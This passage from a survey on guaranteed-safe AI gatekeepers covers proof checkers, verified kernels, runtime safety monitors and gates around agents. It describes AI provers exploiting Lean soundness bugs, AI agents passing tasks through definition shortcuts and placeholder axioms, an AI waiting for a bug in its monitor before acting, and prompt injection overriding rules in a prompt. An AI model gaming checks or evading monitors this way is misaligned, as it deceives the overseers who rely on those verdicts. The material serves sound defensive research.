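However, the receiver has to trust the proof checker, the software that computes the formula, and the rules in the policy. In early systems this amounted to a lot of code. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) put the trusted base of one proof-carrying system for Java at 36,000 lines, which was still smaller than the 50,000 to 200,000 lines in ordinary Java systems.

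### Counting every trusted line

Appel and colleagues wanted to find out how small the trusted base could be. In their version, foundational proof-carrying code, the receiver trusts only the basic axioms of logic and arithmetic, a description of the processor, a definition of safety and a program that checks proofs. The supplier must derive everything else from those foundations, including any rules about programming languages. The processor was a Sparc, and a program counted as safe if it never executed an illegal instruction or accessed memory outside its permitted range.

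| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Description of the Sparc's instructions | 1,465 |
| Proof checker, in C | 803 |
| Axioms of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Total | 2,668 |

More than half of this very small trusted base is a 1,465-line model of the machine, in which 460 lines state how to decode each instruction and 1,005 state what the instruction does to registers and memory. Appel and colleagues explain that all these lines must be trusted because they define terms in the theorem's statement, and an error there means that the supplier proves the wrong theorem. Other definitions normally need not be trusted, because the checker can confirm that they are well formed. A mistaken description of the "load" instruction would let a dangerous program pass with a valid proof.

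The definition of safety takes only 105 lines because the machine description already determines which instructions are illegal. A state is safe if every state reachable from it has a successor, and a state has no successor when its next instruction is illegal. The team described only a subset of the Sparc's instructions and treated the rest as illegal. This excluded some harmless programs but could not cause a harmful one to be accepted, much as an over-approximating world model leads to extra refusals.

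They also designed the checker so that a person could examine it. The axioms and definitions would have filled 22,270 entries in the checker's internal format, so they added a 428-line parser that let people read 1,865 lines instead. Another 55 lines of arithmetic code avoided the need for millions of lines of axioms. The compiled checker had about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for someone to compare with the source by hand in case the compiler had inserted a flaw. On a desktop computer of the time, it still checked a proof of 287,285 lines in about ten seconds. That would be fast enough for a battery gate with a decision due every five minutes, though finding the proof might take much longer.

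Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred lines for a checker therefore looks realistic, at least when keeping it small is the main goal. Checkers in everyday use are bigger. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs as code, and its kernel is the part that accepts or rejects them. Floris van Doorn informally estimated that the kernel has about 20,000 lines and that two independent checkers have 6,000 to 8,000 each (*Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025).

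Running a proof through a second checker guards against bugs in the first. Appel and colleagues did this too, but pointed out that the checker was only a third of their trusted base. They had no second version of the axioms or the machine description, so they proposed to turn the description into a simulator, run programs on it and on a real Sparc, and compare the results.

### A verified kernel

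seL4 is a microkernel, the core of an operating system stripped down to what must run with full privileges. Its developers proved that the C code does what its specification describes. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, give the costs. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and the proof about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and the team spent nine more on improving its proof tools. The kernel was also fast. A standard message between programs took 227 processor cycles, against 206 on a comparable unverified kernel.

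Other verified systems had quite different ratios of proof to code.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 |
| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptography | 407 | 14,400 | 35 |
| RockSalt browser sandbox | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Besides correctness, the developers proved that seL4 enforces its access controls and that an operator can configure it as a separation kernel of the kind John Rushby proposed in 1981. They also showed that the machine code has the same meaning as the C code, which removed the compiler from the trusted base.

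The original proof, which Gerwin Klein and colleagues published in 2009, assumed that the hardware worked, including its memory caches, that the small amount of hand-written assembly code was correct, and that the start-up code had left the machine in the expected state. The theorem therefore applies only to a kernel that is already running properly on a processor that behaves as its model predicts. A proof about the battery likewise depends on the true charge level when the order arrives.

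Fisher and colleagues observe that nobody can state concisely what it means for a microkernel to be correct, whereas a compiler is correct if its output means the same as its input. A long specification makes the proof harder, and people also have to read it.

### Drones and a helicopter

The US military research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to test whether such proofs help against real attackers. The teams worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. DARPA hired professional penetration testers as a red team and gave them the source code, the design documents and six weeks per assessment. They could attack only remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct.

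In the first assessment, before any changes, the red team found serious flaws in every vehicle. The team took over the quadcopter in flight by commanding it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

The quadcopter's developers then rewrote most of its software, about 80,000 lines, in languages and tools that rule out common memory errors. Their main proofs showed that the software never misuses memory, that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually reaches the motor controller. After another six weeks, the red team had not broken in.

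The second phase allowed for unverified software. The quadcopter's mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions, one for verified communication code and the other for Linux and a camera application. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if an attacker had already taken it over. The testers destroyed the camera application during a flight, but in six weeks they could not escape the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software similarly, with the same result.

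Anderson's reasoning about tiger teams implies that a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown. These results are more informative, because the proofs give reasons to expect whole classes of attack to fail, and the red team was in effect searching for routes the proofs did not cover. Six weeks is still a short time, and two of the account's authors worked at DARPA, which paid for the programme.

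The administrator test is the closest precedent for a gatekeeper. An AI in the Linux partition could run any code and still affect the aircraft only through permitted channels, which supports the isolation that Ciliberto and colleagues have to assume. However, the proofs did not cover whether a command was wise. An operator with valid credentials could have flown the quadcopter into a wall, and the third property would have ensured that the motors carried out the command. In the last phase, the developers took a first step toward judging the effects of commands by adding a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

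### Bugs in verified software

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) whose developers had published machine-checked proofs of their main protocols. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the interface code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols.

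Tests of compilers gave similar results. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces means the same as the source program. In 2011 John Regehr and colleagues reported on Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler errors. Fisher and colleagues recount that Csmith had found 325 compiler bugs, including some in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in a front end that its developers had not verified and in its model of the hardware. The middle part, which the proof covered, had none of the errors that Csmith found in every other compiler, even after about six years of processor time. CompCert's developers later fixed and verified the front end.

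These studies are fairly strong evidence that proof removes bugs from the part of a system it covers. They also give reason to suspect the battery gate's translation program, which corresponds to interface code, and its world model, which corresponds to CompCert's hardware model. The hardware model had the advantage of describing a processor documented in a manual.

Counts like these depend on where people look, and interface code may be easier to test than a proof. Still, the pattern continued in 2026. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a Claude agent's search for bugs in a compression library verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing the compressed version of any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found two bugs, both outside the proofs. One, in code that had no specification, could exhaust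 the program's resources. The other was a memory error in the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

### When the prover attacks the checker

Until recently, most people who wrote proofs were honest mathematicians or engineers who wanted to know whether their proofs were right. Appel and colleagues warned that in security, an adversary can study the checker and write a proof that exploits a bug in it. They thought such attacks would be difficult and had not tried them, but by 2026 AI systems could carry them out.

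Lean's developers fixed at least five soundness bugs in its kernel in the second half of 2026. A soundness bug lets someone prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean (2026) announced the first fix on 22 July and credited the discovery to Patrick Hulin, working with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks would also have worked. A gate can avoid all attacks of this kind by accepting certificates only as data and checking them in a separate process.

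The second bug, which Lean (2026) reported six days later, was worse. The kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and an attacker could exploit this even against comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but it had recently had an unrelated one. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw in Lean's kernel, built a false proof that exploited both bugs and passed both checkers.

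*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists three more bugs, which OpenAI found through adversarial testing with AI. An OpenAI agent used one of them to produce two different proofs of a contradiction. In another, which Lean's developers credit OpenAI's Daniel Selsam with reporting, the kernel cached earlier comparisons in a way that meant the order of queries could change the result.

A fault outside the kernel can also make an invalid certificate look valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a fault in a text-handling function to make Lean display a few meaningless lines as a checked proof of the theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a convenience command that accepts the result of a compiled program as a proof step. Anyone who allows this command must trust the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and known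 compiler bugs have produced proofs of contradictions.

Such an attack can happen without anyone intending it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* traces at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to a bug in an older version of Lean's user-facing software, which let invalid proofs through. Developers often train provers by rewarding them for every proof the checker accepts, which rewards exploiting a bug as much as solving a problem. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a researcher with about eight years' experience of formal methods bets that this will happen with Lean's kernel. He considers it unclear whether OpenAI deliberately found all the bugs it reported.

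The illustrative error budget for the battery put the chance of a checker error at one in a million per month. The events of 2026 make that figure look far too low for a single general-purpose checker facing a capable AI. If the chance were one in a hundred, checker error would add as much to the bound as the assumed error in the world model.

### Many checkers for one proof

Lean's developers responded by promising more testing and more independent checkers. The *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) records that the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, had five of them in February. By late November, Lean's results table for the arena listed 36 entries, counting variants, in languages from Rust to COBOL. The arena tests each entry on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Fifteen entries rejected all the invalid proofs, nine accepted at least one, and the other twelve declined or failed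 to finish some. The fastest entry checked Lean's main mathematical library in about a minute, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel.

A battery gate could require several of these checkers to agree, but Kumar's double exploit shows that a designer cannot assume they fail independently. If they did, two checkers that each failed with probability one in a thousand would both accept a false certificate only once in a million. However, an attacker who knows both programs looks for one proof that defeats both, and people who write a second checker often copy ideas from the first. The arena's tests also favour checkers that handle known bugs correctly, so a perfect score is weak evidence about undiscovered bugs.

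Extra checkers still seem worthwhile, because each one forces the attacker to find another flaw and they take few resources to run. For example, the audit *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) reports that Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one run of nanoda checked 1,484,729 declarations without an error.

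Even a flawless checker relies on an assumption about its logic. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* shows that for a claim such as "this program never performs the forbidden operation", a proof can be trusted as long as the logic is consistent. If the program did perform the operation, a finite record of the run would prove it, and a logic that also proved the program safe would contradict itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe it anyway, and this is probably the safest assumption in the gate.

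### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A prover can also follow every rule of the logic and still exploit the statement it has to prove. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 34 of 71 Lean tasks attempted by a group of AI agents passed because of a shortcut in a definition. In another case in the paper, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Software can detect the placeholder because Lean lists every axiom a proof relies on, but it cannot detect the shortcut because Lean has no information about what the author meant by the definition.

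Comparator deals with part of this problem. It takes a trusted copy of the theorem's statement, confirms that the submitted proof establishes the same statement, and allows only approved axioms. In an example from Lean's documentation, the solver must supply a number called "large" and prove that it exceeds 37. Comparator correctly accepts a solver that defines "large" as 38, because the statement requires only a number above 37. If the battery's AI could supply its own definition of "overheating", it could pass just as easily.

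Only the definitions in the final statement matter. The audit of the Riemann proof concerned a complaint that one of the archive's definitions was trivially true. But Lean's developers and the maintainers of its main library had compared the theorem with a separate statement that used only the library's own definitions, so a strange definition inside the proof could not change what that statement meant. Similarly, Appel's receiver did not have to trust definitions that appeared only in the supplier's proof.

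Mathematicians have used the library's definitions for years, whereas software specifications are usually newer and have been read by fewer people. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (February 2026) reported three bugs in a verified cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Cryspen had just written that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. The two firms were quarreling publicly, but part of their disagreement is about what counts as verified code. Code that faithfully implements a wrong specification passes verification but still leaves its users exposed.

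AI makes this more pressing because it can write code and proofs much faster than people can read them. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". It proposes using AI to turn informal requests into precise specifications that tools can check, ranging from a few conditions on a program's output to a complete description from which software generates the code. This could help a battery operator notice that "keep the battery cool" leaves open whether the limit applies to the average temperature or to the hottest cell. Someone still has to choose between them, and an AI-drafted specification may contain a shortcut that another AI later uses.

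### What cheap proof changes

For decades, the effort of writing proofs limited how much code anyone could verify. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* attributes the field's best results to "years of very tedious work by very clever people". In 2017, Fisher and colleagues put the practical limit of the strongest methods at roughly 100,000 lines of code.

AI has removed much of the human effort of writing such proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines, about 27 times as many as seL4's, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort with the same goal.

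The comparison with seL4 makes AI look somewhat better than it should. Machine-written proofs can be wordy, and the agents had published mathematics to follow, whereas the seL4 team had to work out what a correct kernel should do. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* provides some direct evidence from software. It reports that proof work on critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when reviewing the code. Category was describing its own product, but the result fits the older studies, in which proof found errors that other methods had missed.

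Anderson required a mechanism small enough for people to analyze completely, and proofs that take little effort to produce greatly raise that limit for code. A gate's translation program, its fallback routine and the software that estimates the battery's charge could each be many thousands of lines long and still have proofs. Engineers could also verify the checker. Appel and colleagues objected that a proof about their checker would need a larger checker, but they agreed that such a proof would be one more reason to trust it. These proofs could shrink the trusted base where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs.

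The amount people have to read then no longer depends much on the length of the proof. Nobody needs to read Anthropic's 13 million lines, because comparator confirmed that they prove the library's own one-line statement of Fermat's theorem from Lean's three standard axioms. Few engineering projects have such a short statement. Appel's statement of a simple rule about memory on one processor took 1,865 lines, and a rule about fires on a power grid would need a description of cells, pumps, weather and people. The requirement to be "small enough to verify" then mainly limits the length of the statement, and AI makes long statements easier to write.

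Processors are also unusually easy to model, because manufacturers design them to follow a published description of their instructions. When a chip and its description disagree, engineers can usually establish which is wrong. Even so, CompCert's developers had an error in their hardware model. Battery cells are harder to model because they follow no such description, differ from one another, and behave differently as they age.

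The test that Appel and colleagues proposed for their Sparc would also work for the battery. Engineers could run the world model alongside the real cells and compare temperatures every five minutes. If the model allows a rise of at most three degrees and one cell warms by four, the model is wrong. A year of rises within the limit would be encouraging, but it would cover only the orders the battery received that year.

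## Safety monitors that contain a model of the physical world

Engineers already build safety monitors for cars, aircraft and robots. The monitor is a small program that uses a model of motion to predict whether each command from a complex controller could lead to a crash, and overrides the command if it could. These monitors are the closest working precedent for a gatekeeper, and some have machine-checked proofs.

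### A complex controller and a simple one

"Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) describes an architecture called Simplex. According to Crenshaw (2008), Simplex combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

A small checker can confirm that a sorted list is in order and has lost no items. It can therefore be used with any sorting program, however unreliable, if it passes the list to a slow but verified sorter whenever the output is wrong. Unlike this checker, a car's monitor needs a model of the world outside the computer, because a car cannot stop at once. If the monitor waits until the car is in a dangerous position, it may be too late to brake.

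A decision module switches from an unverified advanced controller to a simpler backup when the advanced controller could soon cause an accident, as in the version Dalrymple described. In the original design, the backup and the decision module both belong to the trusted base. Standard methods can produce both components when the vehicle's equations of motion are linear, but most interesting vehicles have nonlinear equations.

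The black-box version that Dalrymple cites removes the backup controller from the trusted base. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the advanced controller proposes a single command. The backup controller then proposes a sequence that begins with that command and ends in a state where the vehicle can safely stay forever, such as parked at the roadside. The decision module simulates the sequence or, if wind and other disturbances matter, computes every state the vehicle could reach. If every state is acceptable, the module stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If any state is unacceptable, or if time runs out, it continues with the sequence it stored earlier.

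The vehicle then stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. A decision module that rejects everything would meet that last condition but be useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: it never gives a command from which the vehicle couldn't recover, the backup finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe sequence.

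The design was tested on a group of F-16 aircraft whose neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks controlled them alone. With the decision module in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

The decision module still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft fly. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this a demanding requirement, because conventional control theory makes the same assumption. Their argument is reasonable for aircraft, whose makers have measured their flight for decades. It is much weaker for a gatekeeper in a new field, where nobody has such a model yet.

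### The distance a vehicle needs

A useful model of motion can fit on one line. Suppose a vehicle drives straight toward a stationary obstacle at speed $v$. It can accelerate at up to $A$, its brakes can slow it at a rate of at least $B$, and a monitor checks its commands every $\varepsilon$ seconds. Before allowing it to accelerate, the monitor has to consider the worst case, in which the vehicle accelerates at $A$ until the next check and only then brakes.

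In that time it covers $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$ and reaches a speed of $v + A\varepsilon$. Stopping from there takes another $(v + A\varepsilon)^2/(2B)$. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for permission to accelerate, where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2B} + \left(\frac{A}{B} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon v\right)$$

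The first term is the distance needed to stop from the present speed. The rest is the extra distance needed in case the vehicle accelerates until the next check. At 10 metres per second, with $A$ = 2 m/s², $B$ = 5 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle needs about 11.4 metres. With a check every 0.5 seconds, it needs about 17.4 metres, so a slower gate has to leave more room.

If the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the vehicle actually needs about 14.0 metres. With an obstacle 11.5 metres away, the monitor still approves the acceleration. The collision was already unavoidable at that point, because even immediate braking would take 12.5 metres. The vehicle accelerates for a tenth of a second, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h). The monitor's software has no bug, and a machine-checked proof of the formula would still be correct.

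A student can verify the formula in a few minutes, but establishing $B$ requires testing the brakes with worn tyres, a full load and water on the road. The designers could enter 4 m/s² instead of 5, an over-approximation that covers every condition in which the brakes achieve at least that deceleration. On a dry road, the vehicle would then keep 2.6 metres more distance than it needs. The designers would still have to know that 4 is low enough. If it isn't, the mistake counts as model error in the gatekeeper's error budget.

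### Checking the model on the road

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer developed ModelPlex to detect such mistakes while the machine is running. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents the method as a way to transfer a safety proof from a model to a real machine. An engineer first writes a model that combines the controller's decisions with differential equations for the machine's motion, and proves the model safe. ModelPlex then derives tests from the model, together with a proof that the machine stays safe as long as the tests pass. These tests cover the whole model, whereas Simplex monitors mainly check the controller's commands. Sensors rarely measure a machine's full state, so *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines that the monitor can only partly observe.

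ModelPlex produces a control monitor and a plant monitor. The control monitor checks whether the model permits a proposed command. The plant monitor checks whether the latest sensor readings are consistent with the model. "Plant" is the engineers' word for the physical machine and its surroundings. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) point out in *VeriPhy* that an exact comparison would be too strict, since real readings always differ slightly from the calculated path. The plant monitor therefore tests a looser condition that the safety proof relies on. For the vehicle, a suitable condition is that the remaining distance is never less than $v^2/(2B)$.

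On the wet road, this test detects the problem too late. When the vehicle finishes accelerating, it is 10.49 metres from the obstacle and moving at 10.2 metres per second. Under the model, it needs 10.40 metres to stop, so nothing looks wrong, and accelerating could not have revealed the weak brakes. A tenth of a second into the braking, the vehicle has 9.49 metres left. Under the model, it needs 9.60 metres at its new speed, so the plant monitor raises an alarm, but the vehicle actually needs 12 metres and can no longer stop before the obstacle.

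If the brakes first showed their weakness during an ordinary stop with 50 metres to spare, the operators could lower $B$ before the weakness became dangerous. The test on remaining distance would miss the fault, because 50 metres is ample under either braking figure. A stricter test that compared the measured braking with 5 m/s² would catch it, but would also give more false alarms. How much a plant monitor can prevent depends on how early a departure from the model becomes measurable and how much room the machine has left then.

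Bohrer and colleagues say that nobody can guarantee the fallback once the physical assumptions have failed. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have sometimes promised more for their own run-time monitors. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents switching to a trustworthy backup as a way to ensure "no unaccounted for risk of unsafe behavior". Switching is probably the best available response, but if the backup was proved safe with the same model, the alarm also casts doubt on that proof.

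### From the model to machine code

VeriPhy automatically generates machine code for the monitor from a proved model, with a chain of proofs connecting the two. The chain is needed because a proof about the model's equations does not cover the program that runs on the vehicle.

The equations use real numbers, which a computer cannot store exactly, so VeriPhy represents each quantity as an interval between two 32-bit integers. If the monitor compares two distances whose intervals overlap, the result is "unknown", and the monitor treats the command as unsafe. CakeML, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof, then translates the monitor into machine code. The final theorem is that the real machine is in a safe state as long as the program reports no violation of the model and does not run out of memory.

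The chain needs three proof tools, since no single one covered motion, arithmetic and compilation. Bohrer and colleagues list what people still have to trust:

- the cores of two general-purpose proof tools, about 12,000 lines in total, and a partly manual translation of definitions between them
- a small program that reads in the proofs
- the software that settles questions of real-number arithmetic
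- the isolation that stops the untrusted controller from overwriting the monitor's memory, which a kernel such as the one in the HACMS drones could provide

This list mostly leaves out the tool that proves facts about motion, because a verified checker repeats the tool's proofs, some of which have about 200,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that the drivers report sensor readings and carry out commands correctly.

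The team tested the result on a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second, using a model even simpler than the braking formula. In the model, the robot could stop instantly, and it could drive only if the obstacle was farther away than it could travel before the next check. The real robot rolled about 2.5 centimetres after a command to stop, so the team built this margin into the measured distance.

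The robot ran with a careful controller and with a faulty one that sped up near the obstacle. The monitor overrode the faulty controller about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 centimetres to spare. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved toward it. In simulations, the plant monitor tolerated small sensor disturbances and raised the alarm for large ones and for obstacles that moved maliciously.

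The experiment shows that a proof about motion can be applied to real hardware without restricting the robot so much that it is useless, although a slow robot facing one obstacle is an easy case. The proof assumes that the sensor readings are correct, but the robot's laser sensor could be wrong by 3 centimetres and had an obstacle detection rate of about 94 percent. If the sensor misses a wall, the monitor can conclude that the way is clear even though it has made no error in its calculations.

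### Guards that have to recognise things

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a machine's world model into two parts. The local model describes what is around the machine now, and the domain model describes how those things behave. In the braking example, the local model consists of $d$ and $v$, and the formula comes from the domain model. Engineers can write a car's domain model by hand, but the local model of a busy street has to include pedestrians, cyclists and traffic signs, and recognising them generally takes machine learning. A guard that relies on learned perception has no better information than the system it guards, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

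The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving Uber car first detected the woman, who was walking with a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two, and later classified her as "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the software never predicted her path correctly. At ordinary city speeds, more than five seconds would have been plenty of time for a braking formula to work if it had received consistent data about her.

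The simplest remedy is to avoid learned perception in the guard. A guard that keeps a drone inside a fixed area needs only the drone's position, which a conventional navigation system can supply. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track.

For cars in traffic, a conventional guard might combine radar with emergency braking. It would miss many dangers, since one American study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current automatic braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions, but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. US regulators will require such systems on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029, under a stricter standard than the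 voluntary one in those tests. Abrupt braking can also create risks, and passengers won't tolerate it often.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest several layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a limiting system usually corrects the plant before the emergency shutdown has to act. In a car, a second perception system with different sensors or training could build a simpler local model. It would surround every object with a generous safety zone, so it would not have to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian. It could make the car change lanes early to avoid something the main system had classified as a harmless cardboard box. Nobody could show that the two perception systems fail independently, because some scenes are hard for both. In San Francisco, for example, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a self-driving taxi, an event few training sets would have included.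 The second system would make emergency braking rarer, but the conventional guard would still provide the assurance.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several conventional guards, each for a narrow set of driving conditions, which they call a micro-ODD (operational design domain). Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a guard for highways would look farther ahead and slow the car gently. A detector would choose between the guards, so it would also belong to the trusted base. Bloomfield and Rushby say only that it is "conceivable" that engineers could build such a detector without AI or with sufficiently trustworthy AI.

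They also favour predictive perception. The system uses its local model to predict the next sensor readings and looks for an explanation when the error is large. If a car ahead suddenly disappears from view, the system can add a possible undetected truck to its model as the thing hiding the car, and slow down or change lanes. This is similar to a plant monitor, except that it also proposes a correction to the model. They expect it to provide only modest assurance. As of 2025, methods that guarantee robustness against small changes in an image had not scaled to the object detector of a self-driving car, and robustness is a weaker property than accuracy.

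The report briefly mentions guaranteed-safe AI and calls the proposals "speculative". That judgement comes in a passage about eliminating faults from AI components, so it applies best to the version in which an AI is proved safe once, before deployment. A gatekeeper that checks every action is much closer to the guarded designs the report recommends, and it has the same problem with perception.

### Multiplying two small probabilities

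Nuclear engineers often install two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. As with two proof checkers, engineers cannot calculate the chance that both will fail by multiplying the two failure probabilities. Experiments with independently written programs have shown that an emergency that defeats one program is more likely than the average emergency to defeat the other.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying probabilities is valid. Bev Littlewood had worked on the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B reactor. Its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, far too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim it had no design faults.

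Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails in a randomly chosen emergency. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could ever make it fail. The pair can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect simple channel always fails when the complex one does. Whether the simple channel has a fault somewhere is a fixed fact about its design, and once $p_A$ is known, that fact gives no further information about whether the complex channel will fail this time. Therefore

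$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

The assessors also have to allow for causes that defeat both channels at once, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant requires. If $C$ is the probability of such a cause, the bound becomes $C + (1-C)\,p_A\,p_B$. In their example, the complex channel fails once in a thousand emergencies, the simple one has a one in a hundred chance of being imperfect, and $C$ is one in 100,000. The bound is then about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from the common causes, so improving the channels could at most halve it.

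The bound applies when either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar formula for a monitor that watches a working controller. It multiplies the controller's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, then adds a term for shared parts such as sensors. A backup must also be able to take over when the monitor raises an alarm. This arrangement suits a Simplex vehicle with a small, verified decision module.

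Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the failures are independent, and a capable AI could break that assumption. Ordinary software does not fail more often because its monitor has a bug, but an AI that searches for bugs in the monitor might attempt something harmful only when it finds one. The only remaining bound would then be $p_B$, which in the example is one in a hundred, a thousand times the product of the two probabilities.

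Littlewood and Rushby do not extend their claim that a monitor may be perfect to the properties it watches. They treat these properties as internal models of an external reality, which work better in some situations than in others, so an engineer can estimate their reliability but should not call them perfect. For example, a monitor aboard American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997 was designed to reject any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as bad data, because it seemed physically implausible. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, exactly as specified, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a while as they tried to recover.

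The multiplication can therefore apply to the braking monitor's code but not to its value for $B$. On a wet road, an aggressive controller is more likely to need the monitor, and the monitor is more likely to be wrong. Similarly, a gatekeeper's designers could argue that their checker is probably perfect, but they would need separate evidence for each kind of situation in which the world model has to be accurate.

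### Why motion fits in a small model

Vehicles are unusually well suited to this kind of monitor. Position, speed and a few limits describe most of what matters for a collision. Nothing on the road can move arbitrarily fast, so the monitor can calculate everywhere each object could be before the next check, and frequent checks keep that region small. A crash is easy to define as two objects being in the same place. A vehicle also usually has a safe state to aim for, such as stopping or, for an aircraft, circling.

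A battery shares some of these advantages. Its cells take time to heat up, so a monitor enforcing a 60-degree limit could refuse to start a five-minute order when the cells are above 57 degrees, if they can warm by at most three degrees in that time. The battery's effects on the rest of the grid are harder to bound because a fault can spread in seconds.

An AI that writes emails, negotiates contracts or edits other people's software has no equivalent of a braking distance, because nobody knows how fast the consequences of a message can grow. Stopping the AI can also be unsafe, for instance when it is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system.

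Dangers are easier to anticipate when the AI has a specific job. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers can anticipate many of them from a system's function and surroundings, and that a medical advice system, for example, has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons. The designers of a general-purpose AI would have to consider every job people might give it and every place they might use it.

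## Tests of gates placed around AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out through tools, such as a file editor, a web client or a shell, which runs typed commands. In 2026 several research groups built gates between such agents and their tools, and many of them cite Anderson's requirements. Most of the groups wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes every credible action-level defence as a reference monitor at the tool boundary.

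### Why a rule in the prompt is not a monitor

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to state the limits in the text given to the model, for example "only change files in this folder". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that such a rule fails all three requirements. The model may not follow it, so the check is not always invoked. The model receives the rule in the same stream of text as the web pages and files the agent reads, so hostile text can override it. And its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can examine completely. Developers can train a model to give the operator's instructions priority, but Li and colleagues argue that this only partly helps with the first requirement and does not help with the other two.

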